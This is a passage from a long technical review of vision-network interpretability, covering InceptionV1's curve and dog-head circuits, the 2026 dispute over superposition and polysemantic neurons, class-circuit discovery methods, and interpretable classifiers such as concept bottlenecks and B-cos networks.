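H(p) measures how fine the texture is at position p, L(p) measures how coarse it is, and s(p) is 1 on one side of the detector and −1 on the other. Suppose H is 3 and L is 0 at a position on the left, and the values are reversed at a position on the right. The response is then 3 + 3 = 6. If both positions have the same texture, the two terms cancel and the response is 0. A detector for another angle differs only in which positions have a positive s.

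The next layer uses these detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b most strongly connected to them, eight are boundary detectors of some kind. A vertical boundary detector responds to a change between fine and coarse detail, whichever side is fine, and also to edges and changes of colour. Other neurons connect to these detectors with negative weights, so they respond less if a boundary interrupts the area that a single object would fill.

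High-low frequency detectors also provide some of the better evidence for the third claim, about similarity between networks. The team found them in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a 50-layer ResNet, always about 30 per cent of the way through the layers. In three networks whose weights they analysed, one of them another Inception model, the detectors again combined a fine group and a coarse group. Curve detectors also appeared in every serious vision network the team examined. But Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal because they had looked at only a few simple features; networks can share early features and still differ in later ones.

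### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so detecting dog heads helps a network trained on it classify the images. InceptionV1 could have done this crudely, with a neuron that responds to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Such a neuron would work in a BagNet, which ignores how distant parts are arranged.

Olah and colleagues describe a more sophisticated circuit, which detects dog heads. Over three layers, some neurons respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right, and the two sets inhibit each other at each step. Neurons in the next layer respond to both. Their weights for the two kinds of head are offset so that the snout falls at the same point whichever way the dog faces. These neurons also receive more direct connections from neurons that detect parts of the head, so the two mirrored paths are only part of the mechanism.

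In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) describes a neuron that responds to a dog's head with a long snout facing right and feeds another that responds to a right-facing head with a neck. The weights between them vary by position, forming a grid that is positive on the right, where the head should be. Nobody could make sense of this grid without knowing what the two neurons respond to.

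Mirrored pairs like these are common in the middle of the network, while rotated copies become rarer. This is probably because dogs in the photographs face left or right but are seldom upside down.

Olah reports that when the team removed the neuron for right-facing heads and necks, InceptionV1 misclassified animals that faced right. This error is more specific than a general fall in accuracy, so it supports the account of what the neuron does. The size of the effect is unknown because Olah's slides do not give the number of pictures tested or labels changed. Nobody rebuilt the dog-head circuit by hand, and nobody has a formula for a snout comparable to the angle and radius that specify a curve.

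### From a curve to a golden retriever

The ten curve detectors make up a thousandth of InceptionV1's neurons, and the 50,000 weights behind them are less than 1 per cent of the network's total. The team expected to study them for a week but took months. It examined most other neurons far more briefly, some for only a few minutes.

Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons, the estimate implies about 850 understood neurons there and about 2,150 in the later layers, or only about a quarter of the neurons in those layers. These figures are the team's own judgement, and most of the 3,000 neurons had passed a much weaker test than handwriting the curve circuit.

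The curve detectors are in the second of the network's nine modules. A response from one of them means that a small area of the picture contains a curve at a certain angle, which could belong to a dog's ear, a plate or a car wheel. The next seven modules have to combine such responses with evidence about fur, eyes and position before the network computes the logits.

Explaining the label "golden retriever" also requires explaining why it scored higher than "Labrador retriever". A dog-head neuron that raises both logits by 3 doesn't change the difference between them, so that difference must come from something else, perhaps coat length or colour. The Circuits project did not trace it through the later modules, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

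## 2020 to 2026: the dispute over neurons that seem to mix unrelated things

Neuron 55 in mixed4e, one of InceptionV1's later modules, responds strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to things a human observer would consider unrelated. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues presented artificial pictures for the neuron that showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that it was not responding to something cats and cars have in common.

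Neurons that respond to unrelated things make it hard to understand a circuit from its weights. A positive weight from a curve detector to a circle detector is easy to interpret, but one from neuron 55 might pass on evidence for a cat or for a car. If the receiving neuron also has two meanings, the weight has four possible interpretations.

The OpenAI team's other example was a circuit. One neuron in mixed4c responds to whole cars, and its weights are easy to interpret because windows excite it from the upper part of the area it covers and wheels from the lower part. In the next module, the car signal passes into several neurons that seemed to respond mainly to dogs. The network already had a neuron for cars alone before it apparently mixed the signals, so the mixing did not look accidental.

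Olah and colleagues suggested that networks save neurons by using the same ones for unrelated things, which they called superposition. For example, each of three dog neurons might respond with 2 to only its own kind of dog, while all three respond with 1 to a car. A later neuron that adds the three responses, subtracts 2.5 and applies ReLU then outputs 0 for any single dog and 0.5 for a car. The earlier layer can therefore represent cars without a neuron reserved for them, as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

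### Three features in two neurons

The smallest useful example has two neurons and three features. The responses of two neurons are a point in a plane, and each feature gets a direction in that plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

d₁ = (1, 0)

d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features are present with strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, the pair of responses is

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃

A later neuron reads feature i by computing ReLU(dᵢ · h), where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

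| Features present | Sums before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2, both at strength 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 2 at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at strength 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone is read exactly, because ReLU sets the negative interference to zero. When two features of equal strength appear together, each is read at half strength. A weak feature that appears with a strong one is read as zero, and all three at equal strength cancel out.

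Whether overlapping helps depends on how rare the features are. If each is present in 1 per cent of images, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 3 images in 10,000. A network that gave two features a neuron each and ignored the third would miss the third in 100 images in 10,000. If each feature is present in half of all images, both arrangements fail on half of the images, so overlapping has no advantage.

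In a larger layer, such as the 832-neuron module mixed4e, two random directions typically have a product of only about 0.035 (1/√832), compared with the −0.5 above. A layer of this size can therefore hold many more than 832 features with little interference, provided only a few are active at once.

In the small example neither neuron has a single meaning, since the first computes f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other and both at 45 degrees to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features, even though the features don't interfere with each other. A network might also store features as something other than directions, or represent a thing only as a combination of its properties. This last possibility became important in 2026.

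### Untangling a layer with a second network

If a layer does hold overlapping features, a list of what its neurons respond to is the wrong list. Researchers therefore train a second network, the sparse autoencoder, to find the features. Let x be the responses of all the layer's neurons at one position. In its basic form, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Vf + b

and training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

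‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The list f holds the strengths of m features, where m is often several times the number of neurons. Each column of V is one feature's direction and has length 1. The first part of the loss measures the error in reproducing the layer as a sum of features. The second part penalises feature activity, and λ sets its weight.

The penalty steers the autoencoder toward the hidden directions. Take the point (−0.5, 0.87) from the example, which the network produces when feature 2 is present alone. An autoencoder with a feature along d₂ reproduces the point with a total activity of 1. One whose features run along the two neurons' axes needs activities of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37, so its penalty is higher.

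The same arithmetic can produce misleading features. Suppose a network stores "red" and "round" at right angles, and the two nearly always occur together at strength 1. Two separate features incur a sparsity penalty of 2, while a single feature along the diagonal incurs only 1.41. Training the autoencoder therefore favours a single feature for red round things, even if every later neuron treats colour and shape separately.

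In vision networks, the results were encouraging but small in scale. Besides finding the missing curve detectors, Gorton split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Klindt and colleagues found some directions in convolutional networks that don't line up with single neurons and are easier to interpret than the neurons, according to an automatic measure they had checked against people's judgements. In another ImageNet classifier, the photographs that most strongly activate one neuron show peacocks and vans, and grouping the photographs by the whole layer's responses separates the peacocks from the vans.

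Separating the pictures doesn't show why they activated the same neuron. If neuron 55 detected some property common to cat faces and car fronts, the rest of the layer would still respond differently to cats and cars, so an autoencoder could separate them anyway. A good score on the usual measures also isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned, because autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can score well too.

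### The same examples, read again

By October 2026, Cammarata was working at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. That month, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that superposition, the explanation he had helped to establish, was wrong for InceptionV1. He wrote that the network's late layers had looked incoherent because of flaws in its design and in the researchers' tools. He calls the essay "a working hypothesis".

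He now thinks that neuron 55 detects a V shape, which cat faces and car fronts share. Leiphone's *推翻一切！* (2026), a Chinese press article on the essay, reports that fox faces, flames and the spreading jets of a fireboat excite the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it. On this account, the search that made the old artificial pictures added whiskers and fur because ImageNet is full of animals, which made those features an easy way to raise the response. Cammarata's team made new pictures with a search that stayed closer to the way real photographs excite the neuron. The team also looked at what inhibited it most.

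The fireboat is the most persuasive example, because we wouldn't expect a neuron for cats and cars to respond to jets of water. The new account also fits a 2017 observation by Olah and colleagues that the neuron responded to foxes. But a person who already has a V in mind can find one in many photographs, and the improved pictures are still artificial, a kind of picture that Geirhos and colleagues showed can mislead. The inhibited pictures also need careful interpretation, because after ReLU the next module receives zero from neuron 55 whether a wheel strongly inhibits it or a blank wall leaves it slightly below zero.

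Cammarata argues that superposition requires a later neuron that reads the car back out of the combination, like the one that subtracts 2.5 in the example above. In the car and dog circuit, he reports, "nothing reads that combination". He also says this was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Dogs dominated their artificial pictures because ImageNet has so many photographs of dogs. The team followed the slopes through the circuit, silenced parts of it, and found that the car signal passes from these neurons to circuits for both cars and dogs. A neuron that detects a front view would be useful to both, which would explain the weight from the car neuron without any hidden storage.

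This seriously weakens the original argument, which rested on that one circuit. It doesn't show that superposition is absent from the rest of InceptionV1, which has about 10,000 neurons and could contain many such circuits that nobody has looked for. The earlier mistake also shows how much a conclusion can depend on how researchers interpret a few artificial pictures.

### A cleaner InceptionV1

The last layer was the hardest part of the network to interpret. Cammarata writes that the OpenAI team found almost no interpretable neurons there when they first studied it. He has since trained versions of InceptionV1 that have the same size and training images but add architectural improvements other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn. He calls 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons in these versions easily interpretable.

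If the old network mixed unrelated things because it had too few neurons, a new network of the same size, trained on the same photographs, should have had the same shortage. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a shortage of neurons was not what made the last layer unreadable. It is weaker evidence that nothing overlaps in the new network. If the improvements include shortcuts like those in ResNet, for example, information can travel past a layer without its neurons having to represent it, and the features that used to make those neurons hard to read may now be somewhere else.

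A lot also depends on what counts as interpretable. The essay's opening summary gives the figure for the last layer with no account of who judged the neurons or how, so it is best taken as Cammarata's own assessment. He is more explicit about a similar audit of a language model, warning that the percentage changes with how many weak responses are counted and what is treated as a single thing. Both choices matter for vision too, since nearly half of the output of curve neuron 379 came from pictures that he had not sorted as curves.

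Two older results differ on whether neurons in later designs are easier to interpret. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) classed 76 per cent of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image networks as interpretable, give or take 12 percentage points because the sample was small. That is far more than the same research group had found at the end of InceptionV1, an older design. But Roland Zimmermann and colleagues found no improvement in later designs when they compared nine networks in 2023. Their participants saw examples but no written description, and the neurons came from many layers, so the results don't directly contradict Cammarata's. They do show that better designs don't automatically make neurons more predictable to people who have no theory about them.

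### Networks with less room

Superposition is supposed to result from a shortage of neurons, so smaller networks should have more neurons that mix unrelated things. Cammarata trained his improved InceptionV1 at sizes that differed by a factor of 300 and found it "broadly legible at every scale". Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger networks had several neurons for particular kinds.

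This is some of Cammarata's best evidence, but it also shows that people mean different things by superposition. The original InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons in its last layer and computes 1,000 logits from them. If a small version had only 60, the 1,000 lists of weights that compute the logits would be directions among 60 neurons, so many of them would have to overlap. Each neuron could still have one clear meaning. "Husky" and "wolf" might share neurons for fur and pointed ears and differ in a neuron for pale eyes. Such a network would distinguish far more labels than it has neurons without combining unrelated things in one neuron. Cammarata disputes the arbitrary kind of packing, in which chance determines which features share a neuron.

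Leiphone reports that Cammarata also tried a much more severe reduction. The layer mixed3b has 480 neurons, including the ten curve detectors, and no connections bypass it. He reduced it to ten neurons and trained the network again from scratch. All ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, doing roughly the work of the original ten curve detectors, and two responded to circles.

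The result is striking, but the superposition hypothesis doesn't clearly predict a different one. Neuron 379 in the original layer is active at 11 per cent of positions. If the other neurons were active equally often, about 53 of the 480 would be active at a typical position, and ten numbers can't represent 53 independent strengths, however their directions overlap. Overlap helps only when features are rare. A network compressed this much has to merge or drop features, whichever theory is right. Compressing a late layer is a fairer test, because features there, such as a breed of dog, are absent from most pictures. The 300-fold range of sizes is more informative for that test.

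### Growth by small steps

Some neurons still respond to a wide variety of things, and Cammarata explains most of these by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to respond to something related, then to something related to that. Cammarata describes a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone gives a visual example in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in fields of flowers and finally to broccoli.

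Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would call such a neuron polysemantic. If superposition had packed them together arbitrarily, almost any feature that rarely occurs with rapeseed could have shared its neuron, and knowing one of the neuron's meanings wouldn't help predict the others. In recursive generalization, each new meaning is close to one the neuron already had. Cammarata says this holds even for the original design. He trained it again, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and saw them spread into "reasonable, adjacent territory".

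One difficulty is that a chain of small steps can connect almost anything. Peacocks and vans can both be blue, and both can look broad and flat from some angles. An observer who chooses the steps after seeing the pictures can nearly always find a chain. Watching the neuron during training is a real improvement because it records the order of the steps, but someone still has to decide which steps count as small. A control would help, such as asking the same observer to find chains between pairs of things drawn at random from different neurons.

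### Replies to the essay

The essay drew attention well beyond the field. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history and that three others criticised it. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the workings of the leading models, and objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the overall picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the essay uses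 the word "readable" too loosely.

Hilton's figure is about the largest language models, so it would change little even if InceptionV1 were almost fully understood. Potts's objection applies to the vision results as well. Cammarata ran experiments, so "hunch" is too harsh a word for the claims about the retrained networks, but it fairly describes the step from those experiments to neural networks in general. Nanda's complaint about the word "readable" is harder to answer. A neuron can be readable in the sense that a person can give it a sensible name, even if that name predicts its responses badly. Gale and colleagues had already found this with neurons that Network Dissection labelled as object detectors.

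Cammarata himself says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. The second point may be the most important reservation, because even if every neuron in a layer has a clear meaning, the layer can carry further information in patterns across neurons. CLIP recognised San Francisco although OpenAI's researchers found no neuron for it, and Gorton's extra curve detectors lie between neurons whose readability nobody disputes. Stevinson and colleagues showed that overlapping features can make a network easier to attack. They controlled the overlap of directions, which doesn't depend on whether single neurons have clear meanings.

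Several studies of language models appeared in November 2026, and on the whole they support Cammarata's essay. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to the essay, conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe briefly. In the one model used for their sparsity figures, keeping only the strongest 7.8 per cent of certain neurons for each piece of text raised the loss by 2.9 per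 cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Even if each neuron can be described briefly, a description of one answer could therefore still be very long. These results don't transfer directly to InceptionV1, because neurons in a language model add their output to a running sum that all later layers share, and InceptionV1's neurons don't. But the "John" neuron is a reason to check what a vision neuron does to later neurons before deciding that it mixes unrelated things.

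### Tests that would decide it for vision

The claim about neuron 55 would be easy to test with drawings, which the OpenAI team used to test curves. If the neuron detects a V, it should respond to plain drawn Vs, its response should change smoothly as the angle opens, and a car with a round front should excite it much less than one with a pointed front. If it detects cats and cars, a round patch with a cat's eyes and fur should excite it without any V, and a martini glass should not. A laptop could run ten thousand such pictures in a few minutes. The test would need a faithful copy of InceptionV1, because Gorton found that the copy in the software library Lucent handled one normalisation step slightly differently, which changed the network's behaviour significantly.

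Researchers could test whether any later neuron depends on the particular combination of responses that a car produces in the car and dog circuit. They would remove only the car neuron's contribution to the supposed dog neurons, leave everything else as it was, and record which later neurons change. If one of these responds to cars but not to other things that face the camera, the 2020 reading would regain some support. A program could also search every pair of neighbouring layers for other circuits with this structure. If it found none, the superposition hypothesis would be in doubt.

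Training the same design many times from different random weights would test more generally whether features are packed into neurons arbitrarily. If chance determines which features share a neuron, cats should be grouped with cars in one network and with something else, such as teapots, in another. If the features that share a neuron have a property in common, the same groups should recur across networks.

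The figure of 99 to 100 per cent should be checked by people who don't know which answer the researchers hope for. They could read a description of a neuron and predict which of two nearly identical pictures excites it more, as in Zimmermann and colleagues' harder task. The test should include neurons from the original InceptionV1, neurons from the improved version, and random mixtures of the improved version's neurons, all described in the same way. Olah and colleagues found in 2017 that random mixtures often looked meaningful. If people can predict the mixtures' responses nearly as well as the neurons', the descriptions depend more on the people who wrote them than on the network.

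## 2019 to 2026: attempts to account for a whole label, from pixels to class

Even if every neuron in InceptionV1 had a clear meaning, explaining the label "golden retriever" would still require saying which neurons produced it and how. Some researchers search a trained network for the part that produces a class. Others design classifiers whose labels depend on reasons people can read.

### Finding the part that produces a class

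A class circuit is a set of neurons or connections that can label pictures of one class correctly without the rest of the network. The usual tests come from research on language models. According to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a circuit should be faithful, meaning it performs like the whole network when everything else is disabled. It should also be complete, meaning no other part of the network can do the same job, and every part of the circuit should be needed.

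A toy network that distinguishes zebras from horses shows how a search works. Four connections feed its zebra logit, and its horse logit is always 9. The search needs a photograph of a zebra and a copy in which a program has painted background over the animal.

| Connection from the neuron for | Adds with the zebra | Adds without the zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 8 | 0 |
| Mane | 8 | 0 |
| Hooves | 1 | 0 |
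| Grass | 2 | 2 |

With the zebra in the image, the logit is 19 and the label is "zebra". The search then replaces the value of one connection at a time with its value from the painted copy. If the label is still "zebra", the search keeps the replacement and removes that connection from the circuit.

1. Swapping grass leaves the logit at 19, so grass drops out.
2. Swapping hooves lowers it to 18, so hooves drop out.
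3. Swapping stripes lowers it to 10, which still beats 9, so stripes drop out.
4. Swapping the mane lowers it to 2 and the label becomes "horse", so the mane stays.

The circuit contains only the mane connection. It is faithful to the label but not complete, because swapping only the mane leaves a logit of 11 and the label "zebra". If the search had tried the mane before the stripes, it would have kept the stripes instead. The result also depends on how the search disables a connection. If it switched the other three off instead of swapping them, the grass would no longer add its 2, and the mane's 8 would be lower than the logit for "horse".

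*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives formulas that measure this more finely than the label does:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

Here m is the logit when only the named part works normally, and "rest" means the network without the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. The mane alone scores 8/17 = 0.47 and 9/17 = 0.53, while the mane and stripes together score 0.94 and 0.06. The paper disables parts by setting them to their average values. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that swapping made good scores easier to get but produced less satisfying circuits.

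### Circuits in real vision networks

Olah and colleagues had found InceptionV1's car circuit by hand, following the largest weights into a car neuron. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* asked what justified ignoring the neuron's other connections. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) replaced the manual judgement with a score for each pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. The score multiplies the earlier neuron's response by the rate at which the later neuron's response changes with it, averaged over example pictures. The program first picks a fixed number of neurons per layer. It then goes back and forth through the layers, choosing again the neurons most strongly connected to those already picked, until the choice stops changing.

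Using 100 photographs of cars and five neurons per layer, the program recovered all four neurons of the hand-found circuit and added other car neurons. To test the effect of removing a circuit, the researchers trained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combined two objects, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas, and gave each combination its own label. Cutting the circuit for one object lowered accuracy on the combinations that included that object and slightly raised accuracy on the others. Without the sports-car circuit, the network spread its predictions for pictures of a sports car with a loafer about equally over all the classes that included loafers. Cutting neurons chosen by the size of their weights, as those in the original car circuit were, had almost no effect.

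Rajaram and colleagues also removed from CLIP a circuit for reading text, by cutting 6 per cent of the connections in one layer. Accuracy on pictures of traffic lights with the name of the wrong colour written on them rose from 3 to 87 per cent. In these tests they only removed circuits, and did not require a circuit to produce the label by itself.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (*Seeing Through Circuits*, 2026) did require this, and used a search much like the one for the zebra. They adapted a method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which had kept 68 of 32,000 connections in a small language model. They applied it to ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and to a version of OpenCLIP. In these networks, a connection carries one component's output to a later component. A component is either an attention head, which moves information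 between patches, or a block that processes each patch separately.

For classes such as tench, church and zebra, the team used 128 correctly labelled photographs and copies with the object painted out. They removed a connection if swapping its values between the photographs and the copies changed the class's logit by less than a chosen threshold. With under 10 per cent of its connections, ViT-B still labelled pictures of the class almost perfectly. The best of the faster, approximate methods needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. Circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more connections with each other than with the circuit for a revolver.

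The painted copies keep their backgrounds, so the search can't find connections that depend only on the background. In the toy network, the grass connection dropped out because its value was the same in both pictures, although it still added 2 to the logit. If a classifier recognised wolves by snow, this search would leave out the connections that respond to the snow. Żukowska and colleagues chose the copies because they wanted circuits for objects, but such a circuit can't show that a classifier ignores the background.

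### Circuits that change with the examples

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times for one class, with a new sample of photographs each time, and the circuits differed. For any two circuits, typically 60 to 80 per cent of their combined connections appeared in both. The team attributes the differences to redundancy in the network, which would make the circuits alternative ways of reaching the same label.

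Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, tried to keep only the stable part. They started with 50 photographs of a class, dropped each with a probability of 60 per cent, and searched for a circuit using those that remained. They did this 1,000 times and kept only neurons that the search almost always selected. If a neuron's true selection rate is above τ and photographs drop out with probability p, then its place in the circuit is certain to survive

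r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

changes to the collection, where a change adds, removes or replaces one photograph. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. The guarantee therefore covers one changed photograph in 50, with 99.9 per cent confidence. With 1,000 photographs per class, the researchers could guarantee stability against 59 changes without losing the method's advantage.

Researchers found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in a 101-layer ResNet. To test each circuit, they switched off all other neurons at the outputs of the network's four main stages and measured how often the circuit gave its class's label.

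| Pictures | Whole network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Blurred ImageNet | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the 1,000 classes | 81% | 93% | 98% |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits kept about 34 per cent of the neurons, while the ordinary ones kept 70 per cent. Neurons that the method left out of the "digital watch" circuit mostly responded to hands and wrists, which often appear with watches.

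The higher score from a third of the network is suspicious, because each circuit was scored only on pictures assigned to its own class. A program that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. The circuits also score higher in the last row of the table, where no ImageNet label is right for the pictures. This suggests that they are more likely than the whole network to give their label, whether or not the object is present.

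In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) corrected for this by subtracting false alarms. Their circuits for all 1,000 classes in AlexNet kept roughly half of the weights and scored 47.5 per cent on average, compared with 52.3 for the whole network. This result is less spectacular but more believable. Most of the circuits overlapped heavily, so they are not 1,000 separate mechanisms.

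Stability also doesn't show that a circuit is the only one. In networks small enough to check every possibility, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations that fitted a single circuit. Circuits may vary even more between networks. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs of one language model and found that similarly accurate networks used one, two or at least three attention heads for the same task.

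### A short list of unnamed parts

A circuit could be faithful, complete, small and stable even if nobody could say what its parts do. ViT-B, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, has about 2,000 connections of the kinds that Żukowska and colleagues count, and their circuits contain up to about 200 of them. Each connection carries 768 numbers for every patch of the image. Someone with a list of these connections would have fewer to examine than in the full model, but would still have to run the circuit to learn what label a changed picture would get.

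However, the list is useful for repairs, even when nobody knows how the network reads text. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits in OpenCLIP that carry the effect of misleading text, and subtracted the typical change it causes along those connections. The share of pictures in which large misleading words determined the label fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on normal pictures fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. Doing the same to an equal number of connections outside the circuits did not help until it had badly damaged accuracy, which is good evidence that the circuits carry the effect of the text.

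An explanation must also name the parts in a way that lets us predict what they do. The parts of the curve circuit had such names, so Cammarata and colleagues could rebuild it by hand. The neurons in the car circuit have plausible names, but these were chosen by looking at the pictures that excite each neuron, which is also how neuron 55 came to be called a detector of cats and cars.

*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) connects pixels to a label for one photograph at a time. The program looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the label and affects each layer much as the full picture does, then draws a graph of the most active neurons. For one photograph of an Entlebucher, a Swiss dog breed, about 5 per cent of the pixels were enough, and with only those pixels an 18-layer ResNet's probability for the breed rose from 0.26 to 0.53. In another picture the selected pixels included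 the dog's leash, a useful hint that the network may be using a shortcut. The graph ranks neurons but doesn't show what each one detects.

### Classifiers that must give their reasons

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that are interpretable from the start. She reasoned that a separate explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because one that matched the network on every input could replace it. The reader doesn't know which inputs those are. In one of her examples, a heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" in a picture of a husky looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

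Rudin also disputed the claim that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her best evidence came from tables of meaningful measurements, such as criminal records, where short rules often do as well as complicated models. Individual pixels have no such meaning, so an interpretable image classifier has to learn its own meaningful features. The designs below do this in different ways. BagNets, which add up evidence from small patches, are another attempt at an interpretable classifier.

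| Design | Test | Ordinary network | Interpretable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype network, 34-layer ResNet | 200 bird species, cropped pictures | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| Concept bottleneck, trained as one network | 200 bird species | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Concept bottleneck with automatically chosen concepts | ImageNet | 76.1% | 72.0% |
| B-cos, 50-layer ResNet | ImageNet | 76.1% | 75.9% |

Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues built the prototype network in 2019 and described its reasoning as "this looks like that". For each bird species it learns ten prototypes, each tied to a patch of a training photograph. Convolutional layers turn a new picture into a grid of number lists, and the network finds the list closest to each prototype. If the squared distance is d, the similarity is

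log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

with a tiny ε to avoid division by zero. The logit for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the network can report that a wing patch in the new picture resembles a wing patch of a known cardinal, and how many points this added.

The explanation gives the arithmetic accurately, but "looks like" means only that two lists of numbers inside the network are close together. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that changes people can hardly see, including JPEG compression, can alter which patches count as similar. The explanation also doesn't show whether two wings match in colour, pattern or shape.

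In concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, a first network scores concepts that people have chosen, such as "black wing" or "hooked beak", and a second part computes the label from those scores alone. The model for birds used 112 concepts. An expert who sees a wrong score can correct it and get a new label. However, people have to label the training images with the concepts. Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this in 2023 by using a language model to propose concepts and CLIP to score them, which made the method practical for ImageNet.

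Moritz Böhle and colleagues changed the basic calculation instead, in the B-cos networks they introduced in 2022. An ordinary neuron computes a weighted sum w · x of its inputs. A B-cos neuron, with weights of total length 1, computes

|cos(x, w)|^(B − 1) × (w · x)

where cos(x, w) measures how closely the inputs point in the direction of the weights. With B = 2, inputs at a cosine of 0.5 lose half of their sum, and those at 0.9 lose only a tenth. Training therefore favours weights that resemble the patterns they respond to. For any one picture, the whole network then reduces to a single weighted sum of the pixel values, and the weights often look like the object. The heat map is an exact summary of that calculation.

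### Concepts that carry more than their names

The concept names in a concept bottleneck can be trusted only if each score contains information about its named concept and nothing else. Suppose huskies and wolves both have pointed ears, so the score should be 1 for both. If the network outputs 0.98 for huskies and 0.91 for wolves, a weight of 50 in the last layer turns that 0.07 difference into a 3.5-point difference in the logit. The stated reason for the label would be "pointed ears", even though the scores could differ because of snow in the photos.

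Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed such leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every other digit, so if the model's concept scores had carried only that information, its accuracy on those digits would have been no better than chance. It did clearly better than chance because the scores also carried other information about the digits.

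A long list of concepts makes the problem worse. If each score is a weighted sum of 2,048 numbers from an earlier layer, then 2,048 different scores are generally enough to recover all of those numbers, whatever the scores are called. In 2024, Divyansh Srivastava and colleagues therefore compared models in which only about five concepts counted towards each label. Marton Havasi and colleagues had earlier rounded scores to yes or no, which removes the small differences but lowers accuracy when the list lacks a concept the task needs. They added a separate channel for whatever the list misses, so part of the evidence for a label is again unnamed.

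In 2025 Antonio Almudévar and colleagues added a training penalty for any information in a concept's score beyond the concept itself, and Enrico Parisini and colleagues proposed ways to measure this extra information, called leakage. Neither approach addresses whether the score responds to the right thing in the picture, so a "black wing" score with no leakage can still be based on the branch the bird usually sits on.

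### Predicting the label of a changed picture

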